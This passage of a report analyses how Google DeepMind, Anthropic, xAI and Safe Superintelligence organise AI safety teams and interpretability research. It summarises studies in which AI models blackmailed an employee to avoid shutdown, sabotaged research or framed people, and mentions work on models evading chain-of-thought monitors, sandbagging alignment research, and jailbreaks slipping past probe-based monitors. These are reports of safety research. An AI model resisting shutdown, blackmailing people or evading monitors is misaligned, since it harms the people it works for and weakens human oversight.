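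In early 2025, a Google DeepMind hiring post described two themes in ASAT's work. AGI Alignment covered interpretability and methods for supervising systems that are hard to supervise. Frontier Safety developed and applied the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, wrote that none of its projects was short of computing power. He estimated that increasing staff by a given percentage would do about ten times as much good as increasing computing power by the same percentage. Shah was trying to recruit people, so he had a reason to sound positive. Even so, the situation he described differed sharply from that of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which also belonged to a research division but had to compete for computing power every quarter.

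### How the long-term team chooses its projects

ASAT researchers mostly choose their own work. In the 2025 post from Google DeepMind, Shah said they had to find enough colleagues to join a project and convince him that it could plausibly reduce risk. Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks somewhat more often. Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, through his formal authority, persuasion and other people's deference, though he called that number completely made up.

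He used to think that the team should work on whatever seemed most important. By 2025, he preferred projects whose results Google DeepMind would clearly want to use at some point, or that needed something outsiders lacked, such as enormous computing power or access to the internal workings of the best models. He changed his mind because he saw plenty of important work of both kinds, and other work did not look much more important.

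This rule ties research to the company's future models without requiring a product to benefit now. A method for catching deception in systems that don't exist yet would qualify if the laboratory would one day want to use it, but a theoretical project that any university could do probably would not. Shah was more likely to suggest that a researcher pursue such a project with outside collaborators. Around ten team members did substantial outside mentoring, and over the previous year they had supervised about 50 researchers who produced roughly 25 papers. A count of the laboratory's own projects would therefore miss some of the long-term research its staff made possible.

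Google's computing systems also influenced what the team studied. Shah wrote that they made everything "medium hard", whether it was normally easy or normally impossible. A small experiment that would take an afternoon on a university computer could take longer at Google, but a huge one became feasible. He saw this as another reason to favour large experiments. An independent unit with its own modest cluster would have an incentive to favour small ones, even if it employed the same people.

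The 2025 post also set goals for the end of that year, which we can compare with the papers that Shallow Review lists.

| Goal for 2025 | Matching work in Shallow Review's list |
|---|---|
| Publish a plan for AGI safety beyond the abilities covered by the company's framework | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |
| Test whether models can act by stealth or reason about their own situation | *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* |
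| Find out when a model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring it, and how that could break | *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* |
| Show that debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge, beats other methods on a realistic task | None |

Shah had expected to meet four or five of his six goals, so one missing result is no surprise. Debate was among the goals furthest from immediate use, which might explain why its result is missing, but it may just have been harder. The list also leaves out unpublished work. Still, the table shows that the team planned long-term research and then published much of it, in a laboratory that was racing to improve Gemini.

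The same list includes a project by Alex Turner and three colleagues, who adjusted the internal activity of Gemini 1.5 to make its answers more truthful. They stopped after Google updated the model and their method no longer worked better than giving it good instructions. If they had been working on an old model at a university, they might have kept refining an outdated technique. But working on a company's current model also means that a product schedule can determine when a research project ends.

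### More work reaches production

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that things had moved into "the midgame" and that ASAT now aimed to "focus more on landing things in production". Eighteen months earlier, Shah had asked only that work be done with future use in mind. The team still described its purpose as reducing existential risk from AI, meaning risks as grave as human extinction.

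A reorganisation of ASAT doesn't explain this change, since the team was still in Google DeepMind and Shah still led it. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) described the team's way of thinking about research as "mostly unchanged" since the 2025 post. That is compatible with the change in its work. If a team prepares methods for models that might one day deceive their supervisors, and such models then start to look close, the same rule for choosing projects leads the team to spend more of its effort installing methods and less preparing them.

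Shah's own beliefs would also push the team in this direction. In December 2025, he told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that researchers could already make step-by-step progress on interpretability and on overseeing superhuman systems. He also expected to foresee most problems, though he accepted some risk of a surprise once AI systems became powerful enough to take over. Someone who shares these views has good reason to test methods on Gemini, and more reason than a researcher with the same manager and computers who expects the decisive failures to appear only in much stronger systems.

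ASAT's surroundings did change, though. In October 2024, Google moved the group that builds the Gemini app into Google DeepMind. This made the laboratory responsible for a consumer product about four months before Shah set out his preference for research that the company would use. He gave a different reason for the preference, and it might have developed anyway. But a team can come under product pressure without changing managers if its whole division takes on a product. Shah acknowledged in 2025 that "constant pressures and distractions from more immediately pressing things" affected AGI safety work to at least some degree, though he thought the extent was an open question.

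### Responsible AI moves closer to the models

Google moved its responsible AI researchers from Google Research to Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in April 2024 that the researchers would work "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety department, which was expanding its AI testing. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai argued that these changes would make it clearer who was accountable and improve the feedback between models, products and users.

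Pichai's examples were nearly all about products. He wanted Google to be the best at offering "accurate, trustworthy, and transparent" AI, and promised standard requirements for launches, more attempts to find weaknesses before release, and wider checks on whether answers matched what users had asked for. The list was understandable two months after the embarrassment over Gemini's pictures. But Pichai announced these priorities in the same note as the researchers' move to the laboratory, so if they did more near-term work afterwards, we couldn't easily tell whether their new colleagues or the scandal had caused it.

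Pichai's note ended with a warning to the whole company about conduct at work, while staff were protesting Google's contract with the Israeli government. He wrote that Google was a business, and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". But researchers who study how AI treats different races, or how armies might use it, can't avoid political subjects altogether, and some may have concluded that less political topics would be better for their careers.

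In a smaller reorganisation that January, Google transferred 90 per cent of its Responsible Innovation team to Trust and Safety, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The team of about 30 people checked whether AI projects complied with the company's published principles. OODA Loop notes that the team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot, and that its founder, Jen Gennai, had suddenly left her role. Both groups already belonged to the global affairs division, so the reviewers got new managers without leaving it, which shows why a division's name reveals so little. Some insiders said nobody had told them how the reviews would work from then on. That uncertainty could have disrupted the team's work more than a change of division would have.

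In 2024, Google had responsibility staff both alongside its model developers and in global affairs. The people who joined Google DeepMind came from a research division, where staff publish papers, whereas the Responsible Innovation team mainly reviewed other people's projects and left few public traces. Because the two groups did different jobs from the start, differences in what they published would reflect their professions more than who managed them.

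### A new head of Google DeepMind

On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave up day-to-day leadership of the lab. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, would run it and report to Pichai. His responsibilities include Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

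Kavukcuoglu took over a laboratory that had missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro in recent months, Fortune (2026) reported, and employees said the reshuffle pulled the laboratory closer to the rest of Google. Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, and The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes how this put pressure on him to deliver quickly. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said in June that Kavukcuoglu "organizes the groups and has them deliver stuff".

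ASAT won't necessarily have to help deliver Gemini now that Kavukcuoglu is in charge. He founded DeepMind's deep learning team, so he could understand the safety researchers' proposals well enough to overrule them, which would give him what Aghion and Tirole call real authority as well as formal authority. But Hassabis also had the expertise and the power, and Kavukcuoglu has worked at the laboratory for 13 years, so the change may be smaller than it looks. ASAT announced its greater focus on production in July, before he took charge. If the team does more production work in 2027, we'll need to compare it with what the team was already planning, not with its 2024 agenda.

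Google was still recruiting for long-term safety nine days after the leadership change, when it posted the job advertisement *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). The advertisement is weak evidence about future priorities, since companies often take weeks to approve a vacancy and this one may have been approved before the change. But it does show that the team still existed in the laboratory and had money to hire.

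### Ninety people leave for global affairs

Later that month, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that about 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to global affairs. Woo had seen the internal email announcing it, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tested whether Google's models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studied how chatbots affect their users, including psychologically. Google planned the move for early September.

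| Date | Who moved | From | To | Google's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Most of the Responsible Innovation team | Their own team in global affairs | Trust and Safety, also in global affairs | A sign of its commitment to responsible AI |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI researchers | Google Research | Google DeepMind | Closer to where the models are built |
| September 2026 (planned) | AI responsibility team of about 90 | Google DeepMind | Global affairs | Brings responsibility teams closer together |

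Google justified the first move as bringing safety staff closer to the models and the second as bringing them closer to other responsibility staff. The second argument has some merit. Trust and Safety was in global affairs in 2024, and if it is still there, specialists in weapons risks will join a division that already has experience of abuse on Google's services. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* quotes a Google statement that the company was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

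Members of the team disagreed. They feared that the move would make them lose sight of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) mentions similar worries about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, some staff were alarmed enough to request transfers to research teams staying in the laboratory, but Google refused.

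They also worried about their independence. On paper, the move would make them more independent of the developers, because Kavukcuoglu, whose models they test, would no longer control their budget or their managers' careers. But global affairs has its own interests. If the team found that a chatbot makes some lonely users lonelier, politicians could quote the study at a hearing where global affairs would have to defend the company. A former Facebook researcher had described a similar conflict with that company's policy staff over limiting misinformation. On the other hand, global affairs staff deal with governments every day, so they may hear about a coming law sooner than a research laboratory would, and could use it to win support for a study that product managers would rather not fund.

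Losing access could affect the team's two kinds of work differently. Weapons testers need early versions of a model, ideally from before refusal training. Psychologists studying how people respond to a chatbot can often use the public version, but may need data about real conversations and permission to publish. Distance from the developers would therefore probably harm the weapons testers' work more, while working beside the lobbyists would probably harm the psychologists' work more. This is an inference from what each job requires, and no published evidence yet supports it.

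The reports describe research teams staying at the laboratory, and nothing suggests that ASAT left. Shallow Review lists a team for evaluations and threat models within Google DeepMind, so some people there can presumably still test for dangerous abilities themselves. They may do more of this testing, and have less time for research, if their former colleagues get models later, so the move could also change the work of a team that stayed.

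The responsibility staff may also have had a part in long-term decisions. In 2024, Google DeepMind advertised for a manager in its responsible development team, ReDI, to prepare analyses for the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from AGI. If ReDI is among the teams that moved, the council must now either get these analyses from another division or find new people to write them.

It is just as hard to tell who has the authority to approve a launch. In July 2026, Helen King, the laboratory's vice-president of responsibility, discussed what would happen if a model reached a critical level of capability before Google had the right safeguards. "Then we would not be launching," she said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), adding that no model had yet reached that level. Google could still keep that promise after the reorganisation, but this would depend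 on the testers in global affairs getting their results quickly to the people preparing the release.

It is too early to say whether the move has changed what the team works on. The news reports appeared before the move, so they describe what staff feared and what Google intended. Three months later, there was no public evidence that the team had lost access to models, gained better access or dropped a project. A study of chatbots and loneliness can take longer than that, and many of the papers published in early 2027 will come from projects that began inside Google DeepMind. Earlier signs of change could include Gemini safety reports that start to describe fewer weapons tests, or tests on later versions of the models, and departures among the people whose transfers Google refused.

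## How do Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence organise safety work?

Google's reorganisations moved safety staff around a company whose main business is something else. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both say they exist to make powerful AI safe, so their researchers might need less protection from their own managers. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024. Leike then joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021 and which sells its Claude models to pay for research. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, which had no product to sell. By contrast, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, has dismissed the idea of a separate safety department.

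### Where Anthropic's teams sit

When Leike joined Anthropic, he said his new team would continue almost the same programme he had led at OpenAI, including weak supervision of strong models and automated alignment research. According to TechCrunch, he would report to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. That October, Kaplan also became Responsible Scaling Officer, overseeing the company's safety policy. The executive above the alignment researchers was therefore responsible for both the science behind new models and the rules meant to restrain them. OpenAI gave Mia Glaese a similar combination of roles in July 2026, and the same worry about one executive settling disputes alone applies to Anthropic.

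Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had a different boss, Jack Clark. Fortune reported in September 2025 that the team was part of his policy division, which is unusual for technical testers. Anthropic moved the team into Clark's new institute in March 2026, so it stayed under him.

In an account of its precautions, Anthropic says its Safeguards team tests how models handle subjects covered by the company's usage rules. The red team and the Alignment Science team publish research on emerging risks, such as AI systems that do AI research. According to the company's job listing for alignment researchers, they often work with the interpretability team, the red team and the people who do fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Outsiders know much less about how Anthropic divides computing power among these teams, or what happens when one of them objects to a training run.

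Most of Anthropic's formal protections apply above the level of individual teams. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a Nasdaq listing, describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the seven founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. These rules make it hard for shareholders to take control from the founders, but they don't directly help an alignment researcher get computing power that Kaplan or a product manager would rather use for something else.

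### From a blackmail test to production training

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models faced fictional dilemmas while working on their own. In one, the model learned from company emails that an employee called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail him. A member of the alignment science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The project came from researchers on the science side, even though it was the red team that answered to the head of policy.

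The demonstration also exposed a fault in Anthropic's own newest models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* and concluded that the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted alone and used tools such as email. In unfamiliar situations, it seemed to fall back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous machines. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

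The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token in the table is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
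| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of correct behaviour did little to reduce misbehaviour. Examples that also gave good reasons for the behaviour worked much better. The most efficient training material was unlike the tests, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Claude rewrote each answer in this material to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

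In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI characters, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements from this sort of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic had already used the narrower remedy in two products, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on situations resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate dropped almost to zero, but the model misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. A manager who looked only at the blackmail score would have had no reason to fund more research. A second, broader audit, which the researchers did not train on, showed that the problem remained. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of incentives predicts trouble when managers reward the one result they can measure, and the second measurement seems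 to have helped the team avoid it.

Kutasov and colleagues applied the newer methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and they describe the steps as their standard process. This is good evidence for placing alignment researchers close to production. An outside group could not have repeated the early stages of Claude's training, and an internal group without access to the next model would have had to rely on others to use its findings. Kutasov's co-authors include Leike, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research, so people from several teams took part.

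The project counts as near-term mitigation because it repaired models that Anthropic was about to sell. It is also partly long-term research, because the researchers wanted good behaviour to carry over to untested situations. They don't know whether it will do so in much more capable models. They ran most experiments on small and medium-sized models and call the alignment of superintelligent systems an unsolved problem.

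The alignment science team also published work with no obvious connection to a release. Posts on Anthropic's research blog from the spring and summer of 2026 describe a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can switch off, and a method for testing defences against an AI that quietly does poor work on alignment research. Helping with production had therefore not replaced all other research, though a list of publications doesn't show how the researchers divided their time.

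### Shared purpose under commercial pressure

In theory, a company founded on safety needs less structural protection for its safety team. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who wants nearly the same thing as his boss can speak freely, and it matters much less which of them makes the final decision. A safety researcher at Anthropic may therefore gain little from a separate reporting line if her managers joined for the same reasons she did.

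Their purpose is now under a good deal of pressure. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still called disappointing by the company's own standards. In March, METR was reviewing the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. By late September, Anthropic had gone through versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and METR had tested 5.5.

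Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which Evan Hubinger set up in January 2024, is responsible for finding ways the company's alignment methods and tests could fail. In 2025 the team wrote a critical review of Anthropic's first report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR, an outside group, also reviewed the report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both groups later reviewed the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would have improved parts of it.

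METR was harsher about another danger, that AI might speed up its own development beyond what people can manage. Anthropic had discussed this in a February 2026 risk report, relying partly on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

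In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's safety policy treats acceleration by a factor of two as a warning sign. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared this with the confidential version that METR read. There, Anthropic's best estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

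One version recorded a doubt that somebody at Anthropic had expressed, as one would expect in a company where safety staff can speak freely. The public version was firmer than the company's own evidence supported. A shared purpose may therefore keep information moving inside a company without ensuring that much of it reaches the public.

METR also spent 11 weeks inside the company that autumn, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. That figure is uncertain, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analysed. Including models from other companies gives 1.4. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence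 that METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. This is a sensible precaution for a company worried about a race, but it would also protect trade secrets before a share sale, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

The acceleration could also affect safety research. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. If AI helps most with such tasks, it may speed up work on tests and filters more than the search for a way to supervise superhuman systems. A team could then shift towards near-term work even if its managers never asked for it. This is an inference, and METR did not study it.

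On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this statement on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, and that an earlier version of the filing had said it might soon meet the threshold. The stock market listing may have encouraged Anthropic to be open, since companies can be sued for hiding known risks from investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company had already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz thought the original filing mentioned such risks only briefly and played down what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

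A safety mission can also become a reason to loosen the rules. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of ability. In the third version, it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues, in part, that responsible developers who fall behind would lose the ability to do safety research. Kaplan told TIME in February 2026 that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors raced ahead. He may be right, but the same argument could justify nearly any release, and staff who believe in the mission may find it especially persuasive. The new version also requires the company to publish concrete goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which could help alignment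 researchers defend a long project when a launch is near.

Employees disagree about how well Anthropic is keeping to its mission. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of model training, left the AI industry because of its risks. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day. A person can evidently share Coxon's fears and still think Anthropic is the best place to work on them. Leike made that choice in 2024, when he said he was joining to continue the superalignment mission.

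The evidence supports only part of the claim. Anthropic's purpose has attracted people who want to do alignment research, and the company has let outsiders examine data that most companies would never show them. But a shared mission did not make outside checking unnecessary. METR, which is outside the company, found the weak argument in February and the misleading emphasis in August. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trust could itself have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

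### Everyone's job at xAI

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, the company named Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. It later hired its own safety staff, though fewer than its main competitors. CNN reported in January 2026 that three of them had recently left: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a team on safety in later training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. None publicly gave a reason. Around that time, people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent. According to CNN's sources, Musk had recently told staff that he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator.

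The following month, one former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job there, and that a separate team would be a fake department with no power, set up to reassure outsiders.

Interviews at other companies partly support that argument. Ahlawat and colleagues met ethics staff who could measure a problem but not make anyone fix it, and a weak department may well let everyone else stop worrying. Schuett's model of risk management also gives the first responsibility to the people who build the product. In its August 2025 safety framework, xAI proposed a similar arrangement, with a named owner for each of its main risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. An engineer who owns the risk of cyberattacks may achieve more than a team that criticises from a distance, if she has time for the role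 and can stop a release.

At xAI, it is hard to see who would do safety research that no product needs. An engineer on a Grok release can add a filter against an obvious abuse, but she is unlikely to spend a year on how to supervise systems smarter than people unless that is her job. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies using evidence up to early June, found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and no procedure that connects a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about release. The institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the company may have had safety staff the reviewers didn't know about. If so, xAI could easily have rebutted the criticism by saying publicly who they were.

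Three departures from a small group would reduce safety work under any structure. They also came while many of xAI's founders were leaving and just before Musk merged the company into SpaceX, his rocket business. A separate safety department might not have stopped the abuse of the image generator, since xAI had a head of product safety until shortly before the abuse. The problem seems to have been that the staff lacked Musk's support.

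### A company without a product

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they designed the company to avoid commercial pressure. They said that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that its business model left safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". In September, Gross told Reuters that the company expected to spend a couple of years on research before bringing anything to market.

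Safe Superintelligence's founders planned to work on safety and capabilities together, as parts of one technical problem, while keeping safety ahead. They did not announce a safety team. xAI also has no separate group responsible for safety, but its staff have product launches to work on. Researchers at Safe Superintelligence have no upcoming launch to take them away from long projects, although they could still spend all their time making the system more capable.

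Safe Superintelligence has no users, which puts its safety research at a disadvantage. Baker and colleagues learned how cheating appears in a model's reasoning by watching a system that OpenAI was developing for use, and Kutasov and colleagues started from failures in a commercial model. Safe Superintelligence must create all such failures itself. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like. He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of the commercial race, which forces companies into difficult compromises.

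Safe Superintelligence can also stay insulated from commercial pressure only while its money lasts. By spring 2025, it had raised about $3 billion, much less than its largest competitors. Sutskever argued that the gap was smaller than it looked, because those companies use most of their computing power to serve customers and only some of the rest for research. But investors valued the company at $32 billion and presumably expect a return. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

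By the end of 2025, Safe Superintelligence had released no model and published no safety framework, and its public statements had been short notices about its purpose, funding and leadership. This secrecy is reasonable if its founders fear that others will copy their ideas. Having no product deadlines gives its researchers time for long-term alignment work, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing how much of that time they have spent on it.

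### Telling mission from placement

Comparing these three companies can't isolate the effect of a reporting line, because each company's founders chose its structure, business model and many of its staff to fit their own beliefs about safety. If Anthropic publishes more alignment research than xAI, its founders' priorities would be enough to explain the difference, and xAI would probably not produce the same papers if it adopted Anthropic's organisation chart.

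Leike and Collin Burns, the first author of OpenAI's paper on weak teachers and strong students, co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* in 2025 with colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. It returned to the earlier paper's question, this time without human labels, after the work had largely ended at OpenAI. This is some evidence that researchers keep their interests when they change companies, and that a company can gain or lose a research subject by hiring or losing a few people. Both men had also worked under research leaders at OpenAI, so the reporting line is unlikely to explain the continuity.

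The Frontier Red Team is a better test of whether a team's place in the company shapes its work, because it moved while Anthropic's mission and the executive above it stayed the same. The institute it joined also includes researchers who study AI's effects on society and the economy. If the team's reports from 2027 cover those subjects more than its work before March 2026 did, its new colleagues would be a better explanation than Anthropic's founding purpose or a change of boss. Even then, the timing would complicate the comparison, because Anthropic's models also became much better at hacking in spring 2026, which gave the team an urgent subject regardless of its place in the company.

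## Do interpretability teams change their questions near model releases?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all employ interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside AI models. These researchers read each other's papers and share many methods, so they are easier to compare across companies than most safety staff. Their results can add to basic science or help a company decide whether a model is fit to release. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers at all three companies took on more practical questions, and at two of the three there is no sign that new managers caused this.

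### Reading a network like source code

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. The lists pass through many layers of neurons, simple units that respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. Engineers can read every number, but the numbers have no labels showing what they represent.

In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared interpretability to turning a finished computer program back into readable source code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes their hope that this would explain current safety problems and perhaps reveal those of future models in advance. If they succeeded, an examiner could look for a hidden goal in the network itself, without trusting the model's good behaviour during a test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that researchers might manage this "before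 models reach an overwhelming level of power".

An early obstacle was that some neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. The best-known example, which Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. If so, a researcher who studies one neuron at a time will see several concepts mixed together.

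### Sparse autoencoders and their disappointments

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to separate the overlapping patterns. It learns a long list of directions, d1, d2 and so on, called features. It then approximates each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

x̂ = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

Each f is zero or positive and measures how strongly a feature is present. In a common version, training tries to make this total as small as possible:

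|x − x̂|² + λ·(f1 + f2 + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies of the activation. The second penalises explanations that use many features, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could copy the activation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. It uses the third because the penalty is lower. A researcher then looks at the texts in which the third feature is strongest. If most are legal contracts, she labels the feature "contracts".

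In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Larger autoencoders generally scored better on the researchers' measures of feature quality.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on the same method and came to regret how it had measured progress. The team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had found designs that copied activations more accurately with the same number of features. But nobody knew how accurate a copy needed to be. An autoencoder could reproduce nearly all of an activation and still miss the small part that shows a model is lying.

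The team learned more when it tried using the features for practical tasks. It had predicted that a harmful-text detector built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. Attempts to use the features to make a model forget dangerous knowledge also went poorly. Autoencoders were still useful for finding things in a model that nobody had thought to look for.

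These results disappointed people who had hoped sparse autoencoders would give a complete list of a model's concepts, but work on the method continued. Anthropic's interpretability team published a new variety of sparse autoencoder in its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 and called the method a valuable tool.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

Nanda's team decided to stop pursuing a complete explanation of neural networks and instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and that suit its skills. Wiblin had written earlier, in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

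Under the new approach, each project needs a proxy task, a practical test of whether the research is getting closer to its goal. If the goal is to find out whether a powerful model is trustworthy, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from recognising that it is in a test. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and invent something new only if those fail. They can still follow their curiosity, but for a limited time and with a practical check at the end. An interpretability researcher might therefore solve a problem without looking inside the model. The team accepted that much of this work was no longer interpretability in the old sense, and said it didn't mind what people called it.

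The team said it made the change mainly because rapid progress in AI had created new problems and opportunities, and because years of interpretability research had produced useful partial results without bringing full understanding within reach. It did not claim that the ambitious work was useless or should stop.

A new reporting line does not explain the change well, because the team belonged to Google DeepMind's long-term safety group both before and after it. Rohin Shah, who led that group, may have influenced the change, since he had already come to favour projects whose results the company would one day want to use. He knew the field well enough to question a proposal, which gave him what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the team's agenda.

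Release schedules had a less direct effect. The team's main example came from a pre-release audit of an Anthropic model. The day after the post appeared, Nanda gave a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, in which he listed the audit among the cases that had influenced his thinking. So a release at one company can change what researchers at another think is worth studying.

The disappointing year with sparse autoencoders is the best-documented cause of the change, and the belief that powerful AI is coming made the lost time seem more serious. If the team had expected to have another 50 years to prepare, it could have responded to the same results by looking for a better way to decompose networks.

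Companies soon used some interpretability methods to protect their products. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and it takes far less computing power to run than a second language model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes systems at Google DeepMind and Anthropic in which a probe does the first check and passes anything suspicious to a language model for further checking. Anthropic's system examines the user's request together with the model's reply, looking for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's system examines only the request, looking for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks still got past every method Google DeepMind tried more than 1 per cent of the time.

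### How interpretability entered Anthropic's audits

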